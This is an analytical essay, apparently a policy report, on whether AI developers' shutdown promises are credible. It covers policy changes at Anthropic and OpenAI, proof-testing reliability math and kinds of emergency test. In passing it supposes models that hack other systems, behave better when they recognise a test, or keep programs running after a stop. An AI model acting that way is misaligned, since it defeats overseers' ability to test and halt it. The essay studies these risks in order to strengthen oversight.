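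Schelling noticed that a threat, unlike a promise, does not have to be carried out if it works, which helps to explain this success. Draghi's promise to the governments was in effect a threat to investors who were betting on a break-up of the euro. If they believed it, they would stop selling and the European Central Bank would not need to buy bonds. They had good reasons to believe it, since the bank can create as many euros as it needs, would probably not have survived the end of the euro, and had already bought more than €200 billion of government bonds under an earlier programme. But the episode shows only that investors believed the promise. The head of Germany's central bank opposed the new programme, and it is uncertain whether the European Central Bank would have kept buying the bonds of a country that broke the programme's conditions.

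An AI developer can't count on the same effect. Investors' belief in the off switch won't stop a model that is breaking into other companies' computers. However widely people trust the developer's promise, it has to pay the full cost of keeping it in each emergency. In this it is more like a government with a battlegroup on call, which would pay most of the cost of acting while others received most of the benefit. The developer may also worry, as the Swiss officials did, that the emergency measure will do more harm than the emergency, particularly if hospitals or banks rely on the model.

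### A known cost against a disputed danger

A developer considering a shutdown can estimate what it would lose far better than it can estimate the danger. It would lose revenue immediately, some customers would switch permanently to a rival, and competitors would keep improving their models. Before listing its shares, Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI in *People must remain in control of the future*, and one of its reasons was the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Both companies want rules that would also bind their rivals,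 so they have an interest in stressing this disadvantage. A prospectus is still fairly good evidence, because a false statement in one carries legal risk.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A company that has repeatedly done this is more likely to do it in an emergency, but outsiders find it hard to check how much the company gave up. When Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one.

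The danger is hard to establish, even with careful testing. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge that it can run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the trials finish.

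OpenAI faced the same uncertainty in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in computer security. It did not wait for proof. Its governance framework describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic has also added safeguards in doubtful cases. These cases are evidence that developers don't always use doubt as an excuse not to act. However, Anthropic says that it could add those safeguards at reasonable cost, and warns that this may not be true of the stricter ones that more capable models would need.

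These incentives also affect how much a company spends on preparing for emergencies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers systematically underinvest in standby capacity because they bear the cost while the benefits are spread across society. They also resist precise triggers, since vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Precise triggers have risks too, because false alarms lead to pressure for looser standards and missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Triggers also require continuous data collection and analysis. If funding for this runs short, monitoring shrinks to occasional check-ins that give no early warning, which makes further spending look even less worthwhile.

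Mengesha's case is mainly theoretical, and he does not measure what developers spend. But he cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When players were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI developers are at least as uncertain about where the danger begins, and they have much more money at stake.

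### Anthropic's changed pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by" that commitment and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the evidence was ambiguous, and the political mood had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might not be able to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". It considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary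 to the spirit of the policy.

In the current version of the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

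This argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't remove the danger if a less careful company releases an equally capable model a month later. But every developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, so by this reasoning none of them should pause. The argument is also much weaker for an emergency shutdown than for a long halt in development. If Anthropic switched off a misbehaving model for two days, its rivals would gain two days, which would hardly be enough for the least careful developer to set the pace for the industry.

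Critics mostly objected to losing a promise they had relied on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such pledges by AI companies worthless. Many expected the company to make some effort on safety, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but not that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The commenter considered the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one massive.

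Anthropic also kept or added some commitments. GovAI, whose initial reaction was "rather negative", notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' safeguards if these are more effective and cost about the same. Under another commitment, it aims to follow the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

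The change fits the theory of time inconsistency quite well, although Anthropic revised its promise openly and before an emergency rather than breaking it during one. The company writes that the situation in which it would pause while others raced ahead "has not yet arisen". Announcing the change in advance was more honest than leaving the promise on paper until it became hard to keep. But competition did not come as a surprise to Anthropic. By its own account, it recognised when it wrote the first policy in 2023 that later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that other companies and governments would have joined in by the time they were needed. Outsiders who took the original pledge as unconditional unknowingly relied on that hope, and it would be sensible for them to check whether other developers' pledges depend on similar hopes.

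### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's policy includes an exception that lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.

 

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If terrorists can get the same help elsewhere, refusing them protects fewer people. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the simplest race to the bottom, because two companies with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards below each other's. But a third company without such a rule could set a very low standard, and both could then drop to just above it. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a reduction would "meaningfully" increase overall risk,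 and several small reductions could each pass that test while adding up to a large one.

The clause makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on how the least careful of its capable competitors behaves. The clause is most likely to matter when competition is fierce, which is also when a company is most tempted to drop its safeguards. Mengesha discusses a similar provision from Anthropic, which lets a developer lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. He approves of this kind of mechanism because it is conditional and transparent, but objects that it relaxes commitments rather than improving the response to harm. A clause could also tighten commitments, for instance by requiring a company to pause if its main rivals did.

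Other critics doubt that the framework would bind OpenAI much even without the clause. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that OpenAI has not bound itself to resist future pressure to release models. He adds that every precaution in the framework also makes business sense. If he is right, OpenAI could follow the framework for years without showing what it would do when safety and profit conflict.

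The timing of OpenAI's rewrite adds to the doubt, because a company that rewrites its rules just as its models reach the thresholds in them can adapt the rules to what it has learned or to what it now wants to do. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. This suggests that OpenAI is responding to what it has learned, but outsiders will need to compare the old and new conditions for a halt to check.

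### Who can order a stop

At OpenAI the decision rests with the chief executive, and the Safety Advisory Group has little independent power. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one year at a time. Employees can object by reporting suspected violations of the framework, and they can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but neither lets them block a decision.

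The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but it has to learn of the problem first. In an emergency lasting a few hours, the chief executive's decision would probably be final in practice.

In late July 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which specialised in the company's most serious risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which cited the Financial Times. This could put safety specialists closer to the engineers who build the models, but it also means no single team has the job of arguing for a stop when the rest of the company wants to continue.

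Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until the policy was rewritten in February 2026, required both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant decisions on training and deployment. This made a stop easier, because either person could withhold consent. But the officer was also a senior member of the company. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Kaplan, who later defended the end of the pause pledge. An officer who shares the company's view of competition is a weaker check on the company than one whose only job is to judge the danger.

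### The case for discretion

A developer could make its promise far more credible by giving up its discretion, for example by programming a model to shut down automatically whenever a monitor raised a certain alarm. Doing this for every alarm would be unwise because some would be false. If false alarms cut off a hospital's software twice in a month, customers and managers would press the company to loosen or remove the trigger. An attacker who learned the rule could also set off the alarm deliberately.

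Rigid rules also become outdated. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. A rule precise enough to bind the company in 2023 would probably have covered some dangers that never mattered and missed some that did. The Swiss officials who set aside the Credit Suisse plan would make a similar point, since in March 2023 they had information that the people who wrote the plan did not.

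Kydland and Prescott would say that good judgement in each case isn't enough, because people act on what they expect the decision-maker to do. A developer's staff will put less work into the shutdown procedure, and may hesitate to raise the alarm, if they expect managers to find a reason to keep the system running.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposes a compromise between fixed commitment and discretion. It shows that a government can do better by handing monetary policy to an independent central banker while keeping the power to overrule the banker subject to a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the government overrules only in extreme circumstances, and the public can rely on the commitment the rest of the time. An AI developer could likewise keep the right to override a shutdown trigger but require its chief executive to obtain a board vote and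 publish the reasons within days. This would leave room for judgement in unusual cases while making the override harder to use as an excuse.

Changing the default would also help. Under most current promises, somebody has to decide to stop a model, so it keeps running or training if people hesitate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless somebody made the case for continuing. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

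## How much does a successful test prove?

A successful test shows that a standby system worked on the day of the test, but outsiders want to know whether it will work at some later time that nobody planned. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants have long studied this problem, in a field called functional safety. Its main international standards are IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for the process industries. The field's calculations cover whether the equipment works, but not whether anyone would be willing to use it.

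IEC 61511 defines a proof test as a periodic test "performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that a repair can return the system to as-new condition or close to it (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*).

### The chance that the system is already broken

Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which dormant failures arise, in failures per year, and let t be the time in years since the last successful test. If the rate is constant, then

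P(broken at time t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. While λt is below about 0.1, this chance is very close to λt. It starts at zero just after a test and climbs in almost a straight line until the next one. If T is the interval between tests, the chance reaches about λT at the end of the interval, and its average over the interval is half of that:

average chance of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

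"On demand" means when somebody needs the system. The factor of one half reflects that a fault found by a test has, on average, been there for half the interval between tests. A failed yearly test therefore suggests that the system had been useless for about six months.

Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, an invented figure that means one dormant failure every five years on average. Yearly tests leave an average failure chance of about 10 per cent, and monthly tests about 0.8 per cent. After five years without a test, there is a 63 per cent chance that the system is already broken. (The straight-line approximation would give 100 per cent, so it no longer works here.) The IEC standards grade safety functions into four levels, and the lowest allows between one failure in ten demands and one in a hundred. Going from yearly to monthly tests would move this system from the bottom edge of the lowest level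 into the next one up, without replacing any equipment.

Long runs of successes are normal even for equipment that will eventually fail. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component that fails twice in a million hours and is tested once a year. On average, it would pass about 56 tests before failing one. But a plant with 25 such components would average about one failure every two years. An AI developer with many data centres could likewise learn about its shutdown mechanism faster by recording each site's results separately.

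### Faults that the test would miss

The formula λT/2 assumes that every test reveals every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic" for many applications, because a realistic test may require engineers to upset a running process, which is often impractical or dangerous.

Test coverage, written C, is the share of possible dormant failures that a given test would reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split the failure rate into a part that the routine test can reveal, Cλ, and a part that it cannot, (1 − C)λ. Faults of the second kind stay hidden until a full test or overhaul. If L is the interval between full tests, then

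average chance of failure on demand ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

With λ still at 0.2, suppose a quarterly partial test covers 70 per cent of failures and a full test takes place every four years. The first term is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.25 / 2, or 1.75 per cent, and the second is 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 / 2, or 12 per cent. The total is about 14 per cent, nearly all of it from faults the partial test does not cover. Running the partial test every day would reduce the total only to about 12 per cent, while halving the interval between full tests would reduce it to about 8 per cent.

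These figures are slightly too high, because the approximation adds the chances of two kinds of fault that can occur together. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) gives an exact formula, which multiplies the chance that no detectable fault has appeared by the chance that no undetectable one has. That formula lowers the 14 per cent figure to about 13 per cent.

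*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, shows the same pattern. It describes a hypothetical valve that should close in an emergency, in a plant that stops for a full test once every four years. The valve's average chance of failure is 3.2 per cent. Adding a partial test every three months would cut that to 1.5 per cent. The partial test would reveal a jammed valve but not one that closes incompletely, and however often the plant repeated it, the chance of failure could not fall below 1.4 per cent.

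HSE also advises that full tests should be much more frequent than real emergencies, because tests are meant to find faults before an emergency happens. If a developer expects an emergency every four years and runs a full test every four years, the next emergency is about as likely to come before the next test as after it.

Plants use partial tests because closing a valve completely usually means stopping production, and stopping and restarting a plant can be dangerous. Operators instead move the valve perhaps 15 per cent of the way, enough to show that it isn't stuck. An AI developer could do something similar by stopping a small share of its machines. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that a company that adds partial tests can keep its schedule of full tests, which improves safety, or run full tests less often, which saves money. In the example above, full tests every two years and no partial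 tests would give an average failure chance of 20 per cent. If the company added the quarterly partial tests, it could wait about six years between full tests with the same average failure chance. So a developer that announces frequent small tests may be no safer than before, and outsiders should ask whether it now runs full tests less often.

Coverage is also hard to measure. Rausand and Lundteigen estimate it by listing the ways in which the equipment can fail, weighting each by how common it is, and multiplying by the chance that the test would reveal it. Applied to an AI stop order, with invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

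| Fault | Share of all dormant failures | Chance that the test reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired credential | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Stop command that fails on new chips | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Machines missing from the stop list | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

Offshore operators can take the shares from databases of past equipment failures. An AI developer with a new and rarely used mechanism has to rely much more on judgement, and it cannot account for faults that nobody has thought of. Any coverage figure it publishes is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

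### How many successes are enough?

An outsider who doesn't know λ can still learn something from a record of tests. If the mechanism has the same chance p of failing each time, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Even a poor mechanism that fails 30 per cent of the time has a 24 per cent chance of passing four tests in a row.

Statisticians turn the question round and look for the largest p that would still give such a clean record at least a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

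upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence

If p were above this bound, a run of n successes would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is a pessimistic limit, so the last column of the table also gives a central estimate, 1/(n + 2). This is the chance that the next test fails if every value of p seemed equally likely before any tests.

| Tests passed without a failure | Time needed with monthly tests | Upper bound on p | Central estimate of p |
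|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 95% | 33% |
| 4 | 4 months | 53% | 17% |
| 12 | 1 year | 22% | 7% |
| 59 | almost 5 years | just under 5% | 1.6% |
| 299 | almost 25 years | just under 1% | 0.3% |

A year of monthly tests without a failure is not enough on its own to rule out that the mechanism fails one time in five. Engineers may have other good reasons to trust it, such as a simple design or experience with similar equipment, but outsiders would need to see those reasons.

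The number of successful tests needed depends heavily on the required confidence. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a reliability goal of 0.99, at a nominal confidence of 50 per cent, for emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants. A generator could demonstrate that with 69 successes in a row. At 95 per cent confidence, it would need 299.

A developer could reach 59 successes in an afternoon by pressing the same button repeatedly, but this would show only that the mechanism worked that afternoon. Every test would pass even if a credential needed for the shutdown were due to expire the next month. The developer has to spread the tests across the dates and conditions in which an emergency might occur.

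Preparing for a test can also make its result misleading. Green and Bell recommend that technicians record the condition in which they found the equipment, whether it would have worked if needed, and the condition in which they left it. If engineers at an AI company spend the week before a test renewing credentials and updating the list of machines, a success shows that the mechanism works after a week of repairs, but it would probably be in worse condition in an emergency.

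### Why a better switch may add little

The mechanism is only one of the three factors in the chance that a response succeeds, along with noticing the danger and deciding to act. Suppose that the chance of noticing is 0.8, the chance of a decision to act is 0.7 and the chance that the mechanism works is 0.95:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.53

The response succeeds about 53 per cent of the time. Raising the mechanism's probability of working from 0.95 to 0.99 increases that only to 55 per cent. A developer would need hundreds of successful tests to demonstrate this improvement, all of them on the step that was already the most reliable.

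Industrial shutdown systems work in a similar chain: a sensor detects the danger, a computer called a logic solver decides what to do, and a valve or switch carries it out. Lundteigen and Rausand add the three parts' chances of failure instead of multiplying their chances of success, which is accurate when all three are very reliable. For the AI example, adding gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05, or 55 per cent, when the true chance of failure is 47 per cent. A bigger difference is who makes the decision. In a refinery it is a computer following a fixed rule, but at an AI company it is usually an executive with a business to run, and pressing the stop button on schedule provides no evidence about what that executive would do.

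### Where AI systems break the assumptions

The formulas assume that faults occur independently and at a constant rate, and that tests resemble emergencies. Refineries meet these conditions only roughly, and AI developers meet them even less closely.

Independence matters most when a company relies on backups. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a system of three components that works as long as any two of them do. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables all three, such shared causes account for about 87 per cent of the system's chance of failing. A developer might likewise install three servers to send its stop order, but if they all use the same login service, an outage of that service would disable all three. The same outage might also silence the monitors and lock the staff on call out of their accounts. The multiplication above would then overstate the chance of success if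 it used success rates from ordinary days.

The standard formula assumes that faults arrive at a constant rate, which fits corrosion better than software. Faults in an AI shutdown mechanism probably arise mostly when something changes, such as when the developer opens a data centre or reorganises the on-call team. Suppose a developer makes one major change each quarter, and each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the mechanism. That is still 0.2 failures a year, and for quarterly tests the formula gives an average failure chance of 2.5 per cent. But if each test takes place the day before a change, a fault lasts for almost the whole quarter and the true figure is about 5 per cent. If each test takes place the day after a change, the figure is close to zero. The developer would therefore do better to test soon after each major change than on fixed dates.

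Rausand and Lundteigen define a perfect test as one that takes place under the same conditions as a real demand, reveals all hidden faults, creates no new ones and leads to a perfect repair. They consider this unrealistic but sometimes close enough. AI tests fall much further short of it than tests of a refinery valve, because the valve stays the same from year to year while each new model changes what the developer is testing. A developer that tests every month and replaces its main model every three months gets only three tests of each model. If all three succeed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the current model's probability of failure is still 63 per cent, however many tests earlier models passed.

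Some earlier test results still count after the model changes, though. A command that cuts power to a machine doesn't depend much on which model the machine is running, so old tests of it remain good evidence if the hardware and software around it are unchanged. Old tests of the monitors are weaker evidence, because a new model may misbehave in ways those tests didn't cover. A more capable model may also leave more programs running on outside servers after a stop, and a capable enough model might recognise a test and behave better than it would in a real emergency. The developer should therefore count successes separately for each part of the response, and restart the count for the parts that a new model affects.

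### How often to test

Testing can do damage. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992), a study for the NRC, compares the risk that a test detects with the risk that it causes. A test can set off an unplanned shutdown of the whole plant or wear out the equipment. Staff may also forget to return a valve to its normal position afterwards, and the equipment may be unavailable during the test.

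More realistic tests can do more damage. For years, US nuclear plants tested their emergency diesel generators with sudden starts that imitated an emergency, without first running the pump that lubricates the engine. These starts caused unusual wear in bearings and other parts. Gentler starts would have avoided this wear but made the tests less realistic.

Kim and colleagues analyzed the valves that close off the steam leaving a boiling water reactor. Testing them while the reactor is running can cause an unplanned shutdown, which puts demands on other safety systems. Using data from 30 reactors in 1985, they calculated that tests less than about 54 days apart caused more risk than they detected. The usual interval was 91 days, but one plant was testing every two weeks. Under their formulas, testing that often would produce about twice the total risk of testing every 54 days. They thought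 that reactors could safely go as long as 150 days between tests, but advised against making an interval much more than twice as long, because operators who seldom perform a test are more likely to make mistakes in it.

The choice of interval has a simple mathematical form if the main cost of a test is that it puts the safety system out of service. Let τ (tau) be the length of each test. The system is then unavailable for a fraction τ/T of the time because of testing, and for about λT/2 because of dormant failures. Testing more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

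best interval T = √(2τ/λ)

Karimi, Rasmussen and colleagues (1978), in *Optimization of Test Intervals for Standby Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, review this formula along with more complicated ones. For a diesel generator, they use a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 hours and a test lasting an hour and a half, for which the formula gives about 13 days. They conclude that assuming a higher failure rate than the real one is not the cautious choice, because it leads to testing too often, which keeps the system out of service for too much of the time.

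The formula works for a single component with a constant failure rate. Karimi and colleagues found no general equivalent for systems with backups and many different parts, so they used a computer program to try out intervals. Human error further complicates the choice of interval. McWilliams and Martz's *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals* includes four kinds of human error in its model.

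The NRC's rules for diesel generators show how the choice can shift with experience. One proposal called for tests at least once a month, and more often for any generator that had failed twice or more in its last 20 demands. This would have caught most bad generators, since one that fails a fifth of the time has a 93 per cent chance of triggering the rule. But a generator with a reliability of 0.95, the pass mark in the same programme, would also trigger it about a quarter of the time and face extra tests because of bad luck. The regulator later cut back on testing. It published *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (1993) after a review of the tests that plants had to carry out while producing power. Its *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994) then allowed plants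 to apply to drop the accelerated diesel tests.

For an AI developer, the largest cost of a realistic shutdown test is probably the interruption to customers, so the calculation has to be in money. Let c be the cost of one test, D the expected number of emergencies a year and H the harm if the shutdown fails in one of them. The same reasoning gives a best interval between tests of √(2c/(λDH)). Suppose a test costs $1 million, an emergency happens once in ten years on average and a failed shutdown does $10 billion of harm. With λ at 0.2, the developer should test about every 36 days. If it bears only $2 billion of that harm and acts only on its own losses, it would test about every 82 days, less than half as often as it should.

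## What kinds of test are there, and what does each leave unchecked?

A developer can test an emergency capacity by reading through its plan, by switching off the whole service, or by several methods in between. The cheap tests don't touch the running system, so they can't show that it would stop. The expensive ones operate the real mechanism, but often on a date everyone knows, which leaves unchecked whether anyone would notice a danger or decide to act. The table lists seven kinds of test and roughly what each costs.

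| Test | Noticing | Deciding | Stopping | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | On paper | On paper | On paper | A few days of one person's time |
| Tabletop exercise | No | Partly | No | Half a day for a dozen people |
| Call-out test | No | Only whether the decision-maker answers | No | A few minutes and some lost sleep |
| Unannounced drill | From the alarm onwards | Yes | Up to the last command | A disrupted day |
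| Red-team exercise | Yes | Yes, up to a point | Partly | Months of specialist work |
| Live test on part of the service | Only with a surprise alarm | Only with a surprise alarm | On the machines tested | Some lost capacity |
| Full live shutdown and recovery | Only with a surprise alarm | Only with a surprise alarm | Yes | Hours of lost service |

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs began sending unintended orders, and the firm took 45 minutes to stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, describes the failure in enough detail to show which tests might have helped.

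Knight had just installed new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician had missed one. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched that program on. The program had kept count of the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function and didn't retest the program, leaving a fault that lay dormant for seven years. The program made more than 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

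Knight had several chances to notice the problem. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it couldn't raise an alarm or block further orders.

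The firm also had no procedure for incidents and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old program then started on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute of the delay.

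### Tests that leave the system alone

In a document review, somebody reads the plan and checks that it names a trigger, a person who can order a stop, a method and a deadline. Many frontier safety policies would fail because they don't name who can order a stop. But a company can game the review by writing a good document, and a plan can pass and still be useless. Knight reviewed its controls in 2011 to comply with a new rule. Its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't ask what would happen if the program that sent out orders malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed.

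A tabletop exercise is better at exposing confusion about who does what. As the imagined emergency gets worse, two managers may discover that each expects the other to decide. At Knight, such an exercise could have revealed that nobody knew when to disconnect. It is a poor test of willingness, though, because nobody loses anything by ordering an imaginary shutdown. A company can also make the exercise easy by choosing an obvious danger or by sending deputies instead of the executives who would decide. A harder version would give the chief executive ambiguous evidence, the actual figure for the revenue at stake and ten minutes to answer.

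In a call-out test, somebody phones the staff on duty at three in the morning and records who answers, how long it takes and whether they can log in. This is probably the most useful test for the effort it takes, because no later step can happen if nobody answers. A company can spoil it by warning staff beforehand or by calling only on weekdays. Even a test run fairly doesn't show what the person who answers would do next.

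### Stop controls on trading algorithms

The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It is part of a wider financial reform that the EU began before Knight's loss, but it covers most of the weaknesses the loss exposed. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and the people watching must include someone who does not report to the trader.

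One of these controls triggers without a human decision. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a control could have stopped Knight's program while the engineers were still arguing about the cause.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* also requires several of the tests in the table. Firms must periodically test how they would contact staff outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. Once a year they must test their continuity arrangements, which include a policy for using the kill function and a way of shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Their annual stress tests must use twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months.

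These stress tests must not affect the systems that handle real trades, so firms will usually have to test a copy. This protects the market, but it could miss a fault like Knight's, which was on one of eight real servers. A copy with the correct software on every server would have passed. The regime also relies heavily on the firms themselves. Each firm's risk managers write the annual report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and its senior managers approve it.

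National regulators haven't enforced the rules uniformly either. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing on areas where their practices had diverged, including testing and the controls that block bad orders. According to the law firm Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should also guard against small changes that add up to a large, untested one. AI developers have the same problem if they update a model every few weeks and consider each update too small to need a new shutdown test.

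### Surprise drills and simulated attacks

In an unannounced drill, responders receive an alarm they believe is real. They investigate, call the person in charge and prepare to stop the system, and an organiser intervenes just before the last command. This tests the decision under something like real pressure, as long as staff don't suspect a drill. If the company holds one in the last week of every quarter, they will soon learn to expect it. People who suspect a drill will order a shutdown more readily than they would in an emergency, which makes the result look better than it should. Frequent drills can also lead staff to mistake a real alarm for another exercise.

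A red-team exercise adds an opponent who is trying not to be noticed. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important banks and other financial firms to run this kind of test, normally at least once every three years. The law calls it threat-led penetration testing. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the bank and how. A red team then uses those methods against the live systems behind the bank's critical services for at least twelve weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example with a login, so that the exercise also tests the inner defences. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank must produce a plan to fix the weaknesses.

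Of the tests in the table, this one gives the best evidence of whether defenders would notice an attack, because they have to find it among weeks of ordinary traffic. It gives weaker evidence of whether they would stop one. The control team has to halt the attack before it does serious damage, so the bank never has to choose between losing money and cutting off its own payment system. The bank also proposes which systems to include, subject to the authority's approval, and a badly maintained one could go untested if both overlook it. The detailed findings stay confidential, which is sensible for security but leaves customers with little to judge by.

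Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders from industry, government and civil society which projects would do most for AI security at a reasonable cost. Standards for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness and incident-response playbooks third, but neither was among the ten projects participants considered most important. Some of the report's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations.

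### Failures on purpose at Google and Netflix

Google has run a company-wide exercise called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who managed it, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). Hundreds of engineers and other staff took part over several days each year. They broke live systems on purpose, and the organisers barred key experts and managers from helping, to find out whether everyone else could cope. This is a good way to find procedures that only one person knows. The exercises also tested ordinary business processes such as emergency communication, which often turned out to be as fragile as the software.

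Krishnan acknowledged that DiRT took up a lot of engineers' time, caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. But when an exercise caused an outage, the people who could repair it were already on hand, which would not be true of an outage at a random time.

Netflix made this kind of test routine. Its program Chaos Monkey, which it described publicly in 2011, switches off randomly chosen servers that are handling real customers. Netflix ran it in working hours, when engineers were available to fix whatever broke. In a larger exercise called Chaos Kong, engineers simulate the loss of a whole region of Amazon's data centres and move customers elsewhere. They watch how many people start a video each second and end the exercise if the number falls too far. When an Amazon service failed in one region in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption and credited these exercises.

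An AI developer could copy much of this, but Netflix wanted its service to continue when parts of it failed, whereas a shutdown should leave nothing running. Engineering for the first goal can defeat the second, because a resilient system automatically restarts its work in another data centre when one goes offline. The Indian Express (2026) lists this among the reasons AI systems are hard to switch off, noting that they run in many data centres with backup systems that preserve work during an outage. A developer that has only practised surviving failures may therefore have built a system that restarts work it was ordered to stop.

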